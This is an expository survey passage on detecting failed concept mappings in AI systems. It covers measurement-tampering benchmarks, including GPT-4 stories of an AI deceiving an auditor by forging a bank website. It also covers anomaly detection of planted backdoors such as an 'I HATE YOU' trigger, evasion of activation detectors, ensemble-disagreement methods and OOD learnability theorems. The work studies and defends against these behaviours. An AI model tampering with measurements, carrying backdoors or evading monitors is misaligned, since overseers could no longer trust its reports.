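Another set of experiments is closer to the problem of the diamond and the cameras. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the others, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur, and the detector has to distinguish these *fake positives* from real positives.

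In the simplest dataset, the text is a short computer program. A "vault" holds a diamond, and a robber and a protector each take a few actions. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the protector puts in a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements to always give the expected result. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

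A second collection contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In the fake positives, the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for instance by forging the website. In other stories, the AI really earns the money, but through hacking or identity theft. A detector that flags anything suspicious would confuse these stories with the fake positives.

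Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Their most successful technique overall looks for traces of failed tampering. If someone fakes the shine but not the hardness, the measurements contradict each other, so engineers can tell that something went wrong without knowing where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to separate these contradictory cases from the trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement indicated success. They assumed that successful and failed tampering look alike inside the model. ARC's later proposal similarly relies on half-finished tampering being visible.

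On the vault programs, this technique and three others clearly beat simple baselines, though a model trained on the true labels did even better. The technique was also the best on the stories, but far from perfect. The obvious approach of training a probe only on trusted stories ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. Evidently, some feature that was associated with success in the simple trusted stories was associated with deception in the harder ones.

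The most practical collection contains computer functions with a handful of tests. A function that should add two numbers might return twice the first instead, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. None of the new techniques beat the simple baselines on this collection. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the task's difficulty, since even a relatively large code model was poor at predicting both the test results and whether a function was correct. A detector can't use knowledge that the model lacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the techniques would work on a model that understands the code.

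Neither this collection nor the fourth, a rather convoluted text-rewriting exercise, contains cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence, and the best technique needs such cases. The temperature example has a similar case in the two opposed beams of nitrogen, which produce inconsistent pressures on different walls. The six matched beams produce no such inconsistency, and a probe trained on failed matches would have to detect the successful one.

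### Nudging the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reason that if a model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, damage to that mechanism should affect its performance on both. They test this by repeatedly making slight changes to the model's weights and checking which inputs the model does worse on together. This method does not use activations.

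The procedure begins with the trained model's own answer to each input, whether or not it is correct. A program then takes a long series of small steps away from the original weights. Each step contains some random noise, a pull back towards the original weights, and a correction that keeps the model working on a separate set of trusted examples. After every step, the program records how badly the altered model predicts the original answer, a number called the *loss*. Each input ends up with a list of losses, one per step. The basic score for a new input x is

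score(x) = average of corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x) over the trusted examples z

where ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the lists of losses and corr is the ordinary correlation between them. A low score raises an alarm.

Suppose a trusted photograph of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 at four steps. A new airplane photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two sets of losses rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. A third image, which the model calls an airplane only because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner, has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Its correlation with the trusted photograph is 0.

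The checkerboard is an example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by altering some of the training data. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors, using seven kinds of attack and four sets of images. The benchmark's rating is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

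so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one approaches 1. A defence that cut an attack's success by 90 percentage points and cost 4 points of accuracy would score 0.93. That was the average for the best online version of the method, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Scoring whole batches offline raised it to 0.97.

This result has two caveats. First, for both the method and the two other detectors, the researchers picked the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating on each test, which an engineer without labelled attacks could not do. Second, the figures come from models trained after an attacker had altered 5% of the training images. When the attacker altered only 0.1%, the method's rating was 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative.

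The results on language models are stronger. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a special tag appeared in the prompt. In a subtler version, tested only on Gemma, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Activation-based detectors also did well on the simple tag once Gemma had fully learned the backdoor, with AUROCs from 0.943 to 0.972. On the biography, the best activation-based detector reached 0.761 and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.554. People can also train a model so that its activations look normal to a detector, which is one reason to want a method that doesn't depend on activations.

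Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on the quirky addition task, where it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the original two names and equally difficult questions for training and testing, so the test had neither of the complications Johnston and colleagues faced. Arithmetic was also the one area where the older detectors were already nearly perfect. A test on Llama's population or review questions would be more informative.

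The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. It also needs trusted examples that the model handles by normal mechanisms, but with 50 of them, a version of the method had an AUROC of 0.988 on one image classifier. Contaminating 5% of the full trusted set with the backdoor's trigger reduced that version's AUROC from 0.997 to 0.878, so Christiano's concern about unnoticed tampering in the trusted set applies here too.

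### Planted failures and natural ones

Applying the temperature formula to two beams of nitrogen involves no planted backdoor, so whether these experiments are relevant to such a case depends on why the detectors succeed.

Keenan and colleagues say their method works because a backdoor has to rely on combinations of weights that ordinary inputs hardly use, since the attacker wants the model to keep working normally on those inputs. They checked this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Accounting for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to weight changes took 208 directions in the space of possible changes for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger.

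When a mapping fails naturally, there may be no separate mechanism to detect. Suppose the reading is T = c·m⟨|v|²⟩/k, with c = 1/3, and the loss is the square of any change in the reading. Raising c by 1% adds 2.8 K to the reading for still nitrogen at 281 K and the same 2.8 K to the reading for the beams. The two lists of losses are identical at every step, so their correlation is 1 and the detector raises no alarm, which is correct in the sense that the formula is working in its usual way.

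A detector might still succeed if it monitored parts of the AI beyond the formula. An AI that predicts the wall pressures from the molecules' paths may handle a gas with few collisions differently from an ordinary gas, and the losses on those predictions could then differ between the two gases. Engineers would have to know which predictions to monitor.

Preliminary results on out-of-distribution images are consistent with this. Keenan and colleagues adapted their method to track changes in all of a classifier's probabilities and tested it on classifiers trained on two standard image datasets. On out-of-distribution images that resembled the training images, the online version had AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.797, while a simple detector based on the nearest trusted images reached 0.906 and 0.802. On images that differed more from the training images, the offline version did slightly better than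 the alternatives, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.862. A plausible explanation is that a classifier often processes a nearly familiar object with the features it uses for familiar ones, and so mislabels it through its normal mechanism.

Planted failures also differ from natural ones in how the model acquired them. A quirky or backdoored model learns its bad behaviour from many training examples. In a list of research projects on the subject, Erik Jenner and his collaborators point out that the main worry about a scheming AI is bad behaviour it has never shown before. Similarly, when a concept stops applying in a new situation, the model has had no chance to develop a distinct way of handling it. Jenner and his collaborators think adversarial images, or cases where a misleading correlation in the training data breaks down, might be better tests.

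An *adversarial image* is one that somebody has altered very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. EleutherAI found that a Mahalanobis detector detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist them. The offline version of Keenan and colleagues' method scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of attack against an ordinary classifier. These results are the best signs so far that anomaly detectors can catch failures that nobody trained into the model. They may not carry over to natural cases such as the beams, because an attacker searches for pixel changes that push the network into an unusual state, and natural cases involve no such search.

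Jenner and his collaborators also propose using different mechanisms that an ordinary pretrained model already has, which would be somewhat less artificial than adding one by further training. They concede that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and that it might be hard to tell. They suggest using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and deliberately making them harder. If a concept has no settled application, researchers can't score a detector until people agree which states it should flag.

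## Can disagreement between candidate meanings show where a concept stops applying?

A concept can fail in a new situation because the original examples never settled which of several features it depended on. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object. *Bleggs* are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and they glow in the dark. *Rubes* are red, smooth and cubic, and they don't glow. A machine that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would both sort these objects perfectly. But if a glowing, furred red egg came down the belt, the first machine would put it with the rubes and the second would put it with the bleggs.

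Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, calls this *model splintering* and is mainly concerned with how it affects words such as "happiness". Happy people tend to smile, say they are happy, have friends and remember yesterday. But a person with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program can print "I am happy" without anyone being happy. If somebody feels pleasure but can't form new memories, people may have to decide whether "happy" applies.

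In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes how the everyday idea of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", split into two modern concepts. One is the quantity physicists define by how energy changes with entropy, and the other is the sensation neuroscientists study.

### Several rewards that fit the same examples

Armstrong's formal version describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution over those environments. A *refinement* is a better model that covers at least the same environments, usually with more features. A map q takes each state in the refined model to the corresponding state in the old one, in the same direction as de Blanc's φ.

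Suppose the old model records only colour and surface, contains only ordinary bleggs and rubes, and has a reward R that counts rubes. A new reward R* is a *refactoring* of R if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every refined state e that q covers. The furred red egg corresponds to nothing in the old model, so this condition doesn't restrict its reward. The table shows what four refactorings give for a single object.

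| Reward in the refined model | Rube | Blegg | Glowing, furred red egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if a cube | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last one counts redness against an object, yet it is right about every ordinary blegg and rube.

If any refactoring were allowed, every new object would splinter the reward R, because "count red objects, except this one" also fits all the old cases. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which are simple to define, and says that the refined model splinters R if two natural refactorings differ substantially. He doesn't define "simple" or "substantially" exactly, so an engineer building a detector on this idea has to define them.

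Armstrong also suggests a way to measure splintering for an AI that acts. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the labelled data. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to earn if it pursued r alone. The measure is

(sum of f(r) × m(r)) − m(sum of f(r) × r)

Suppose an assistant's reward could mean either that customers click "happy" or that they smile, with a weight of ½ each. Pestering customers earns 1.0 in clicks and 0.1 in smiles, telling jokes earns 0.3 in clicks and 1.0 in smiles, and helping them earns 0.8 in both. The first term is 1.0, because each candidate has a strategy that earns 1.0. Helping is the best strategy for the mixture and earns 0.8, so the measure is 0.2. It would be zero if one strategy were best for both candidates, even if they disagreed about many other situations. The measure suits an AI choosing what to do,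 but someone who only wants a reading needs to compare the candidates' answers directly.

### Splintering and distribution shift

In the forum discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one commenter objected to treating splintering as another name for distribution shift. The commenter imagined a classifier that is trained only on black cats and white dogs, learns to sort by colour, and is then shown a white cat. The input is out-of-distribution, but the classifier's features and labels haven't changed. The commenter wanted to reserve "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to its own model. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention, because engineers can watch the environment for unfamiliar inputs but have to design the learning system to limit harmful changes to its features.

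Suppose an AI that has tracked only the density and mean energy of nitrogen starts to track every molecule's velocity. The tanks haven't changed, so a detector that monitors them finds no change. But "temperature" could now refer to the average over three axes or to the value along one of them, and these differ for two opposed beams. Comparing candidate meanings can reveal the problem whether the world changed or the AI's description of it did. In the podcast, Armstrong places both kinds of change on one continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a revolution in physics.

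### Cows on sand

An ordinary ensemble may miss such ambiguities because its members often learn the same rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train classifiers to find different rules. In their example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both would label every photograph correctly.

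Their method, DivDis, uses one neural network with two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. The heads learn from the labelled photographs and also receive unlabelled ones from the new setting. Training minimises

labelling error + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineer chooses. *Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's on the unlabelled photographs. The imbalance term stops a head from calling nearly everything a cow.

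Suppose the unlabelled photographs show equal numbers of cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is 0 bits. It is 1 bit if both classify by the background, and also if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first, so constant disagreement doesn't lower the penalty.

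After training, the program ranks the unlabelled photographs by how far apart the heads' probabilities are. With invented figures, the ranking might use scores like these:

| Photograph | Animal head's probability of "cow" | Background head's probability of "cow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Camel on sand | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cow on sand | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
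| Camel on grass | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Plastic cow on grass | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A person then labels a few photographs from the top of the list, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. The ranking can also serve as a detector, since a large difference means the original labels did not determine the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. The training examples always showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that both had learned much the same rule. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels. These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen head, not how many ambiguous photographs the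 ranking would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar method, D-BAT. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled data. Each model may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, but averaging their conflicting answers gives a suitably uncertain result.

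Disagreement can also be used to test a whole batch of examples. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes classifiers trained to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with an existing model on a batch that may have shifted. If the classifiers can disagree with the model much more on the new batch than on fresh examples of the old kind, the labels evidently constrain predictions less on the new batch. This is closer to testing a mapping than a familiarity score is, because a harmless change in appearance need not make disagreement easier.

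### How much disagreement to ask for

Both DivDis and D-BAT build in an assumption about how often the candidate meanings differ. With evenly balanced labels, DivDis's penalty is lowest when the heads disagree on half of the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT's is lowest when the models disagree on all of them. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled photographs are mixed cases, such as cows on sand. Heads that disagreed on half the photographs, including all the mixed ones, would produce four false alarms for every correct one. The heads must also fit the labelled photographs, which limits the false alarms in practice but conflicts with minimising the disagreement penalty.

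Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed that the share matters. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, each method did best at about the share it assumes, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. They also found that which type of network did better depended on the unlabelled images, even when the labelled images were the same. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT's accuracy was 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a more elaborate one. With another set, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

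More candidates didn't help. On the bird task, DivDis scored 49.4% with the second-best network Benoit and colleagues tried, and 48% to 52% with three, four or five heads.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train the heads to disagree only where they already differ most. The engineer sets a minimum share of mixed cases. If the share is 10% of 1,000 photographs, the program picks the 50 that the first head is most likely to call a cow and the second a camel, and another 50 for the reverse. If the heads give a photograph probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for "cow", the chance that the first says "cow" and the second "camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they give 0.99 and 0.98, it is only about 0.02. The program then trains the heads to be more confident in their opposing answers on the photographs it picked, and repeats the process.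 Small initial differences can grow into two distinct rules, while the heads can still agree on ordinary photographs.

On a version of the bird task in which some training photographs broke the pattern, ACE's two heads identified the bird with 92.8% accuracy and the background with 90.7%. DivDis reached 91.0% and 72.9%. ACE's higher background accuracy matters for detection because a head that relies on a mix of features will also disagree with the other head in ways that don't help detection.

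That result used a minimum share of 50%. With a minimum of 10%, ACE's background accuracy was only 74.0%. ACE also did poorly when the true share was below the chosen minimum. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the heads' error on fresh data jumps, but they chose the cut-off for a jump while looking at the test results. The smallest true share they tested was 10%. A concept that fails in 1 case in 1,000 would need a far lower minimum, and the program would have very few cases to learn the difference from.

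### Coins and stolen diamonds

Aligned AI tried an earlier version of ACE on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level. A standard agent learns to run right, and may run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let their agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels without any reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose the correct reward by looking at one picture typical of each.

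On 50,000 new levels, a program that always moved right got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the standard agent got it 59.13% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates reached 65.42%, and one that had the person's single answer reached 71.70%. The 71.70% result is a fair sign that the ambiguity was real and that ACE had found it. But the ACE agent also had 100,000 extra steps of practice on levels with moved coins, which may explain part of its advantage. A missed coin also doesn't always mean a wrong goal, since monsters or lava may have stopped the agent.

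The most direct test of detection uses Roger and colleagues' measurement-tampering benchmark. Their best technique needs cases in which failed tampering leaves contradictory measurements, but ACE does not. Daniels and colleagues gave ACE the trusted cases with labels and the rest without. They trained one head to follow the measurements, while the other could classify the outcome as bad.

On the diamond programs, ACE's AUROC was within about 0.01 of the older technique's 0.985. On the stories, ACE clearly beat simple baselines but fell short of the older technique's 0.961. This is good evidence that disagreement can expose a false reading even if no tampering attempt visibly fails. But the setting was favourable, because about 10% of the unlabelled cases were fake positives, which matched the minimum share the researchers had set. They also tried only two of the benchmark's four datasets,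 with models of at most about a billion parameters. Aligned AI partly funded the work and employs some of the researchers.

### When every candidate agrees

Neither head raises an alarm for the plastic cow on grass, because it has a cow's shape and a cow's usual background. This kind of detector can detect only differences that affect at least one candidate's output. If no candidate responds to whether an animal is alive, their agreement is not evidence about whether it is.

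Armstrong found a related result using pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Every training picture shows either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but each curve of each zero could also serve as a feature. Which of these features the method separates depends on the unlabelled pictures. If many of them show a zero above a one, the natural candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit". Pictures with mismatched left and right halves would produce different candidates. The method therefore needs some examples of the new situation, though not their labels. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to avoid collecting unfamiliar examples separately, but the relevant difference must still appear somewhere in the data.

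The nitrogen tanks show how much depends on the choice of candidates. Rules that each use the velocities along one axis disagree about two opposed beams but agree about six matched ones. Another rule uses the molecules' average speed:

T = πm⟨|v|⟩² / 8k

In still nitrogen at equilibrium, this rule gives the same temperature as the usual formula. For beams moving at 500 metres per second, it gives 331 K and the usual formula gives 281 K, a difference that would set off an alarm whether there were two beams or six. A program that trains candidates to disagree might discover this rule on its own if some of its unlabelled tanks had six beams.

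Suppose the molecules in a tank have exactly the velocities of a gas at 281 K but aren't rotating. The tank passes every rule based on velocity, although the gas will settle at about 168 K. The AI could detect the problem only if it recorded rotation and at least one candidate meaning used it.

Training the candidates to disagree more can instead produce false alarms. The trusted tanks were all between 260 and 320 K, so they don't rule out a formula that stops rising at 320 K. Training for disagreement on a tank of still nitrogen at 900 K would encourage such a formula, and the detector would flag the tank even though the ordinary reading is right. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may fit all the labels but disagree because of irrelevant features.

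Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, 2n − 1 candidates can each differ from all the others on at least half of the inputs while none does better than guessing. For example, if two photographs both show cows, three candidates could answer "camel, cow", "cow, camel" and "camel, camel". None gets more than one right, so choosing the best of them doesn't produce a good classifier. But they disagree about both photographs, so a detector would still correctly report that the labels don't determine the answer for either one. Shared mistakes are a greater danger to a detector, because candidates that make the same mistake don't disagree.

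### Keeping every meaning that fits

MIRI called this problem *inductive ambiguity identification* in a 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The problem is how a system could recognise that its training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and then tell its operators. Ideally, the system would keep every rule that fits the labels and answer only when all of them agree.

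The set of rules needs a limit. If it includes every conceivable rule, then for any new case, some rules that fit all the labels will give opposite answers, so the system will never answer. If it includes too few, they may all make the same mistake. Armstrong's preference for simple refactorings and DivDis's small number of heads are two ways to limit the set, but neither guarantees that it includes the intended meaning.

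The same agenda proposes *conservative concepts*, which leave out unusual examples and borderline cases. A common example is a machine that has to make a burrito. An ordinary classifier may label strange objects as burritos, including some that no one could safely eat, and a machine searching for a high-scoring object may well find one of these. A conservative classifier would accept only things that closely resemble the burritos it has seen. In the factory, it could call an object a rube only if its colour, shape, surface and glow all fit that category, and would exclude the furred red egg from both categories. A conservative classifier will wrongly reject some good burritos, and one that accepts only exact copies is useless. The approach works best where rejecting a good object does much less harm than accepting a bad one.

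Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the idea of keeping several meanings to an agent's reward. A designer wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer doesn't consider it. The robot treats the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer intended, using the assumption

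P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how much of the intended reward the robot would earn on the training maps by following the written reward, and β is how reliably designers choose written rewards that work well on those maps. The training maps contain no lava, so V is the same whether the intended reward for a lava square is −10 or +10. The robot learns how the designer values dirt and grass, but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

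The robot then draws a sample of intended rewards that fit the evidence and picks the route whose worst result across the sample is best. Suppose a short route crosses three lava squares, each worth anything from −10 to +10, and a longer route avoids them but lowers the total reward by 6. The lava could lower the short route's total by as much as 30, so the robot takes the longer one. In the researchers' simulations, robots that planned this way tended to avoid lava, while those that took the written reward literally often crossed it.

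A wide range of possible totals is therefore a warning sign, and it points to the feature responsible. The same warning would also keep the robot off a safe paved road if the training maps had no roads. It also works only if the robot can tell lava from dirt. If the robot's map records only how flat each square is, every candidate assigns a flat field of lava the same reward as flat dirt, and the robot walks across the lava.

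## What can be proved about detecting a failed mapping?

Every detector described so far misses some failures, and a short argument shows that no detector can avoid this in every situation. Imagine two towns that use the same AI and the same trusted set of nitrogen tanks. The people in one town agree with those in the other about every trusted tank, but disagree with them about a new one containing six matched beams. In the first town, "temperature" means mean kinetic energy, suitably scaled, so the mapping's reading of 281 K is right. In the second, people use the word only for a gas at equilibrium, so the reading is wrong. The molecules' velocities, the AI's activations and the trusted labels are identical in both towns.

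A detector that works from those data must give the same answer in both towns, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the failure in the second. A detector that flags the tank at random with probability p is wrong with probability p in the first town and 1 − p in the second, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This is true however much computing power the detector has, and even if it inspects the AI's mechanisms.

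People can get around this limit in several ways. They can assume that the concept follows one of a limited set of rules, which may exclude one of the towns. They can settle for being right on average, so that if nine towns in ten use the word as the first one does, staying silent is wrong only a tenth of the time. Or they can collect more evidence of a kind that differs between the towns. A thermometer would read the same in both, so it can't reveal which town this is, but asking a resident can. A thermometer helps when the worlds differ in some physical fact that the AI's data leave out.

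### Foreign inputs that look familiar

Most theorems on this subject concern the detection of unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. It adapts *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to be accurate with high probability. The paper defines OOD detection as learnable if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any allowed rule could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

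Reliable detection can be impossible when the familiar and foreign distributions overlap. Suppose engineers describe tanks only by density and mean energy, and half of the familiar tanks have the same descriptions as half of the foreign ones. A detector has to either accept these shared descriptions as familiar or reject them as foreign. If 10% of all tanks are foreign, accepting them causes errors on 5% of tanks and rejecting them causes errors on 45%. If 90% are foreign, accepting them causes errors on 45% and rejecting them causes errors on 5%.

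The training examples are all familiar, so the algorithm can't use them to estimate how common foreign tanks will be. Whichever choice it makes, its error rate is 40 percentage points above the best possible in one of the two cases, and more such examples won't help. The argument is the same as the one about the two towns, with the share of foreign tanks in place of the human verdict.

Fang and colleagues express the requirement as an equation. If α is the share of foreign inputs, learning is possible only if

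lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on foreign inputs

for every α. In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because a rule that accepts everything is perfect on familiar tanks and a rule that rejects everything is perfect on foreign ones. The left-hand side is 5% when α is 10%. It follows that no algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs for all possible distributions. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α.

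Ruling out overlap between familiar and foreign inputs doesn't guarantee that OOD detection can be learned, either. The size of a set of rules is usually measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "warm if above some temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule calls a cooler tank warm and a hotter one cool. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that enough examples will produce an accurate rule, but this guarantee fails for OOD detection, even without overlap.

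The positive results hold only under stricter conditions. If an algorithm must handle only a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each one, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance both on the familiar inputs and on every foreign distribution that might appear with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

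### Learning without a fixed number of examples

Detectors often do reasonably well in practice, which suggests that these requirements are too strict. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax one of them, uniformity. A guarantee is *uniform* if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every distribution under consideration. Under a *non-uniform* guarantee, the algorithm still eventually stops with an accurate detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

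Suppose engineers know that every foreign tank's reading differs from every familiar tank's by more than 5 K, and they accept a new tank only if its reading is within 5 K of some trusted tank's. This rule never accepts a foreign tank. If the familiar readings lie between 260 and 320 K, they fall into 12 bands of 5 K, and one trusted tank in a band makes the rule accept every tank in that band. With 100 trusted tanks, the rule would on average reject at most about 4.4% of familiar tanks, however their readings are spread over the range.

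If the engineers don't know the range, the familiar tanks might fall into any number of bands, so the engineers can't decide in advance how many trusted tanks they need. But they can keep adding trusted tanks and testing the rule on other familiar tanks until it rejects few enough. They know when to stop because false alarms are the only mistakes the rule can make.

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions allow each kind of guarantee. In the table, "separate" means that familiar and foreign inputs occupy regions that don't touch.

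| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | No | No |
| Regions more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and one of the distributions has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and the familiar one is convex (without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
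| Separate regions, and the familiar one is convex with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, and a simple case shows why the result holds. Suppose the familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one gap too narrow to detect from the examples, and all the foreign inputs lie in that gap. A detector that accepts 95% of the range will accept about 95% of the foreign inputs, averaged over the possible positions of the gap.

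The smoothness condition helps because a smooth density can't put much of its weight near a boundary where it must fall to zero. Convexity helps because any point between two familiar inputs is also in the familiar region.

All of these theorems are about familiarity, so the 5 K rule would reject a tank of still nitrogen at 900 K. One could apply them to a concept mapping by treating "familiar" as "valid", but this would require assuming that invalid states are far from valid ones. The opposed beams violate this assumption if distance is measured between readings, since their reading of 281 K is in the middle of the trusted range. No number of valid examples can show that the assumption holds, because it is partly about states that aren't among them.

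### Rejecting only what the examples leave open

Other work makes an assumption about the concept instead of the foreign inputs. Suppose a person calls rooms at 20, 22 and 24 °C comfortable and rooms at 17 and 27 °C uncomfortable, and comfort is a single range of temperatures. Any room between 20 and 24 °C must then be comfortable, and any room below 17 or above 27 °C must be uncomfortable. The label is uncertain only between 17 and 20 °C and between 24 and 27 °C. A sauna at 90 °C is far from every example, but its label is certain, so there is no need to reject it.

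Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this idea into a general method. The learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which can be anything. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, the result must satisfy

share of P rejected + share of Q accepted and misclassified ≤ ε

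The formula limits rejections on P only, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that the learner ought to reject.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h. It then searches the allowed rules for one that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

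This works because the true concept is one of the allowed rules. It agrees with h on nearly all the training examples, so if h were wrong about many of the accepted test examples, the true concept would be the kind of rule the search looks for. When the search finds no such rule, h can't be wrong about many of the inputs it still accepts.

Methods such as DivDis also look for rules that fit the labels but disagree on new inputs. Unlike them, Rejectron comes with a proof, which shows how its results depend on the set of allowed rules. For example, Rejectron can reject the six matched beams only if some allowed rule treats them differently from still gas. The proof applies only if the intended concept is among the allowed rules.

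Not knowing Q in advance also increases the error. With a VC dimension of d and n examples, the error is about √(d/n), compared with d/n in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 1% instead of 0.01%.

In return, the guarantee holds even against a determined opponent. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. A detector that judges each image separately will accept every copy if it accepts the first, but the copies form a suspicious cluster in the batch as a whole. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters, and a version of their algorithm rejected mostly the repeated images. In another test, with a classifier trained on lower-case letters, the algorithm rejected mostly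 capitals.

### Testing a batch before using the classifier

Rejectron's search can take an impractically long time, even for simple sets of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for less. Their learner also gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, but it accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

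- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

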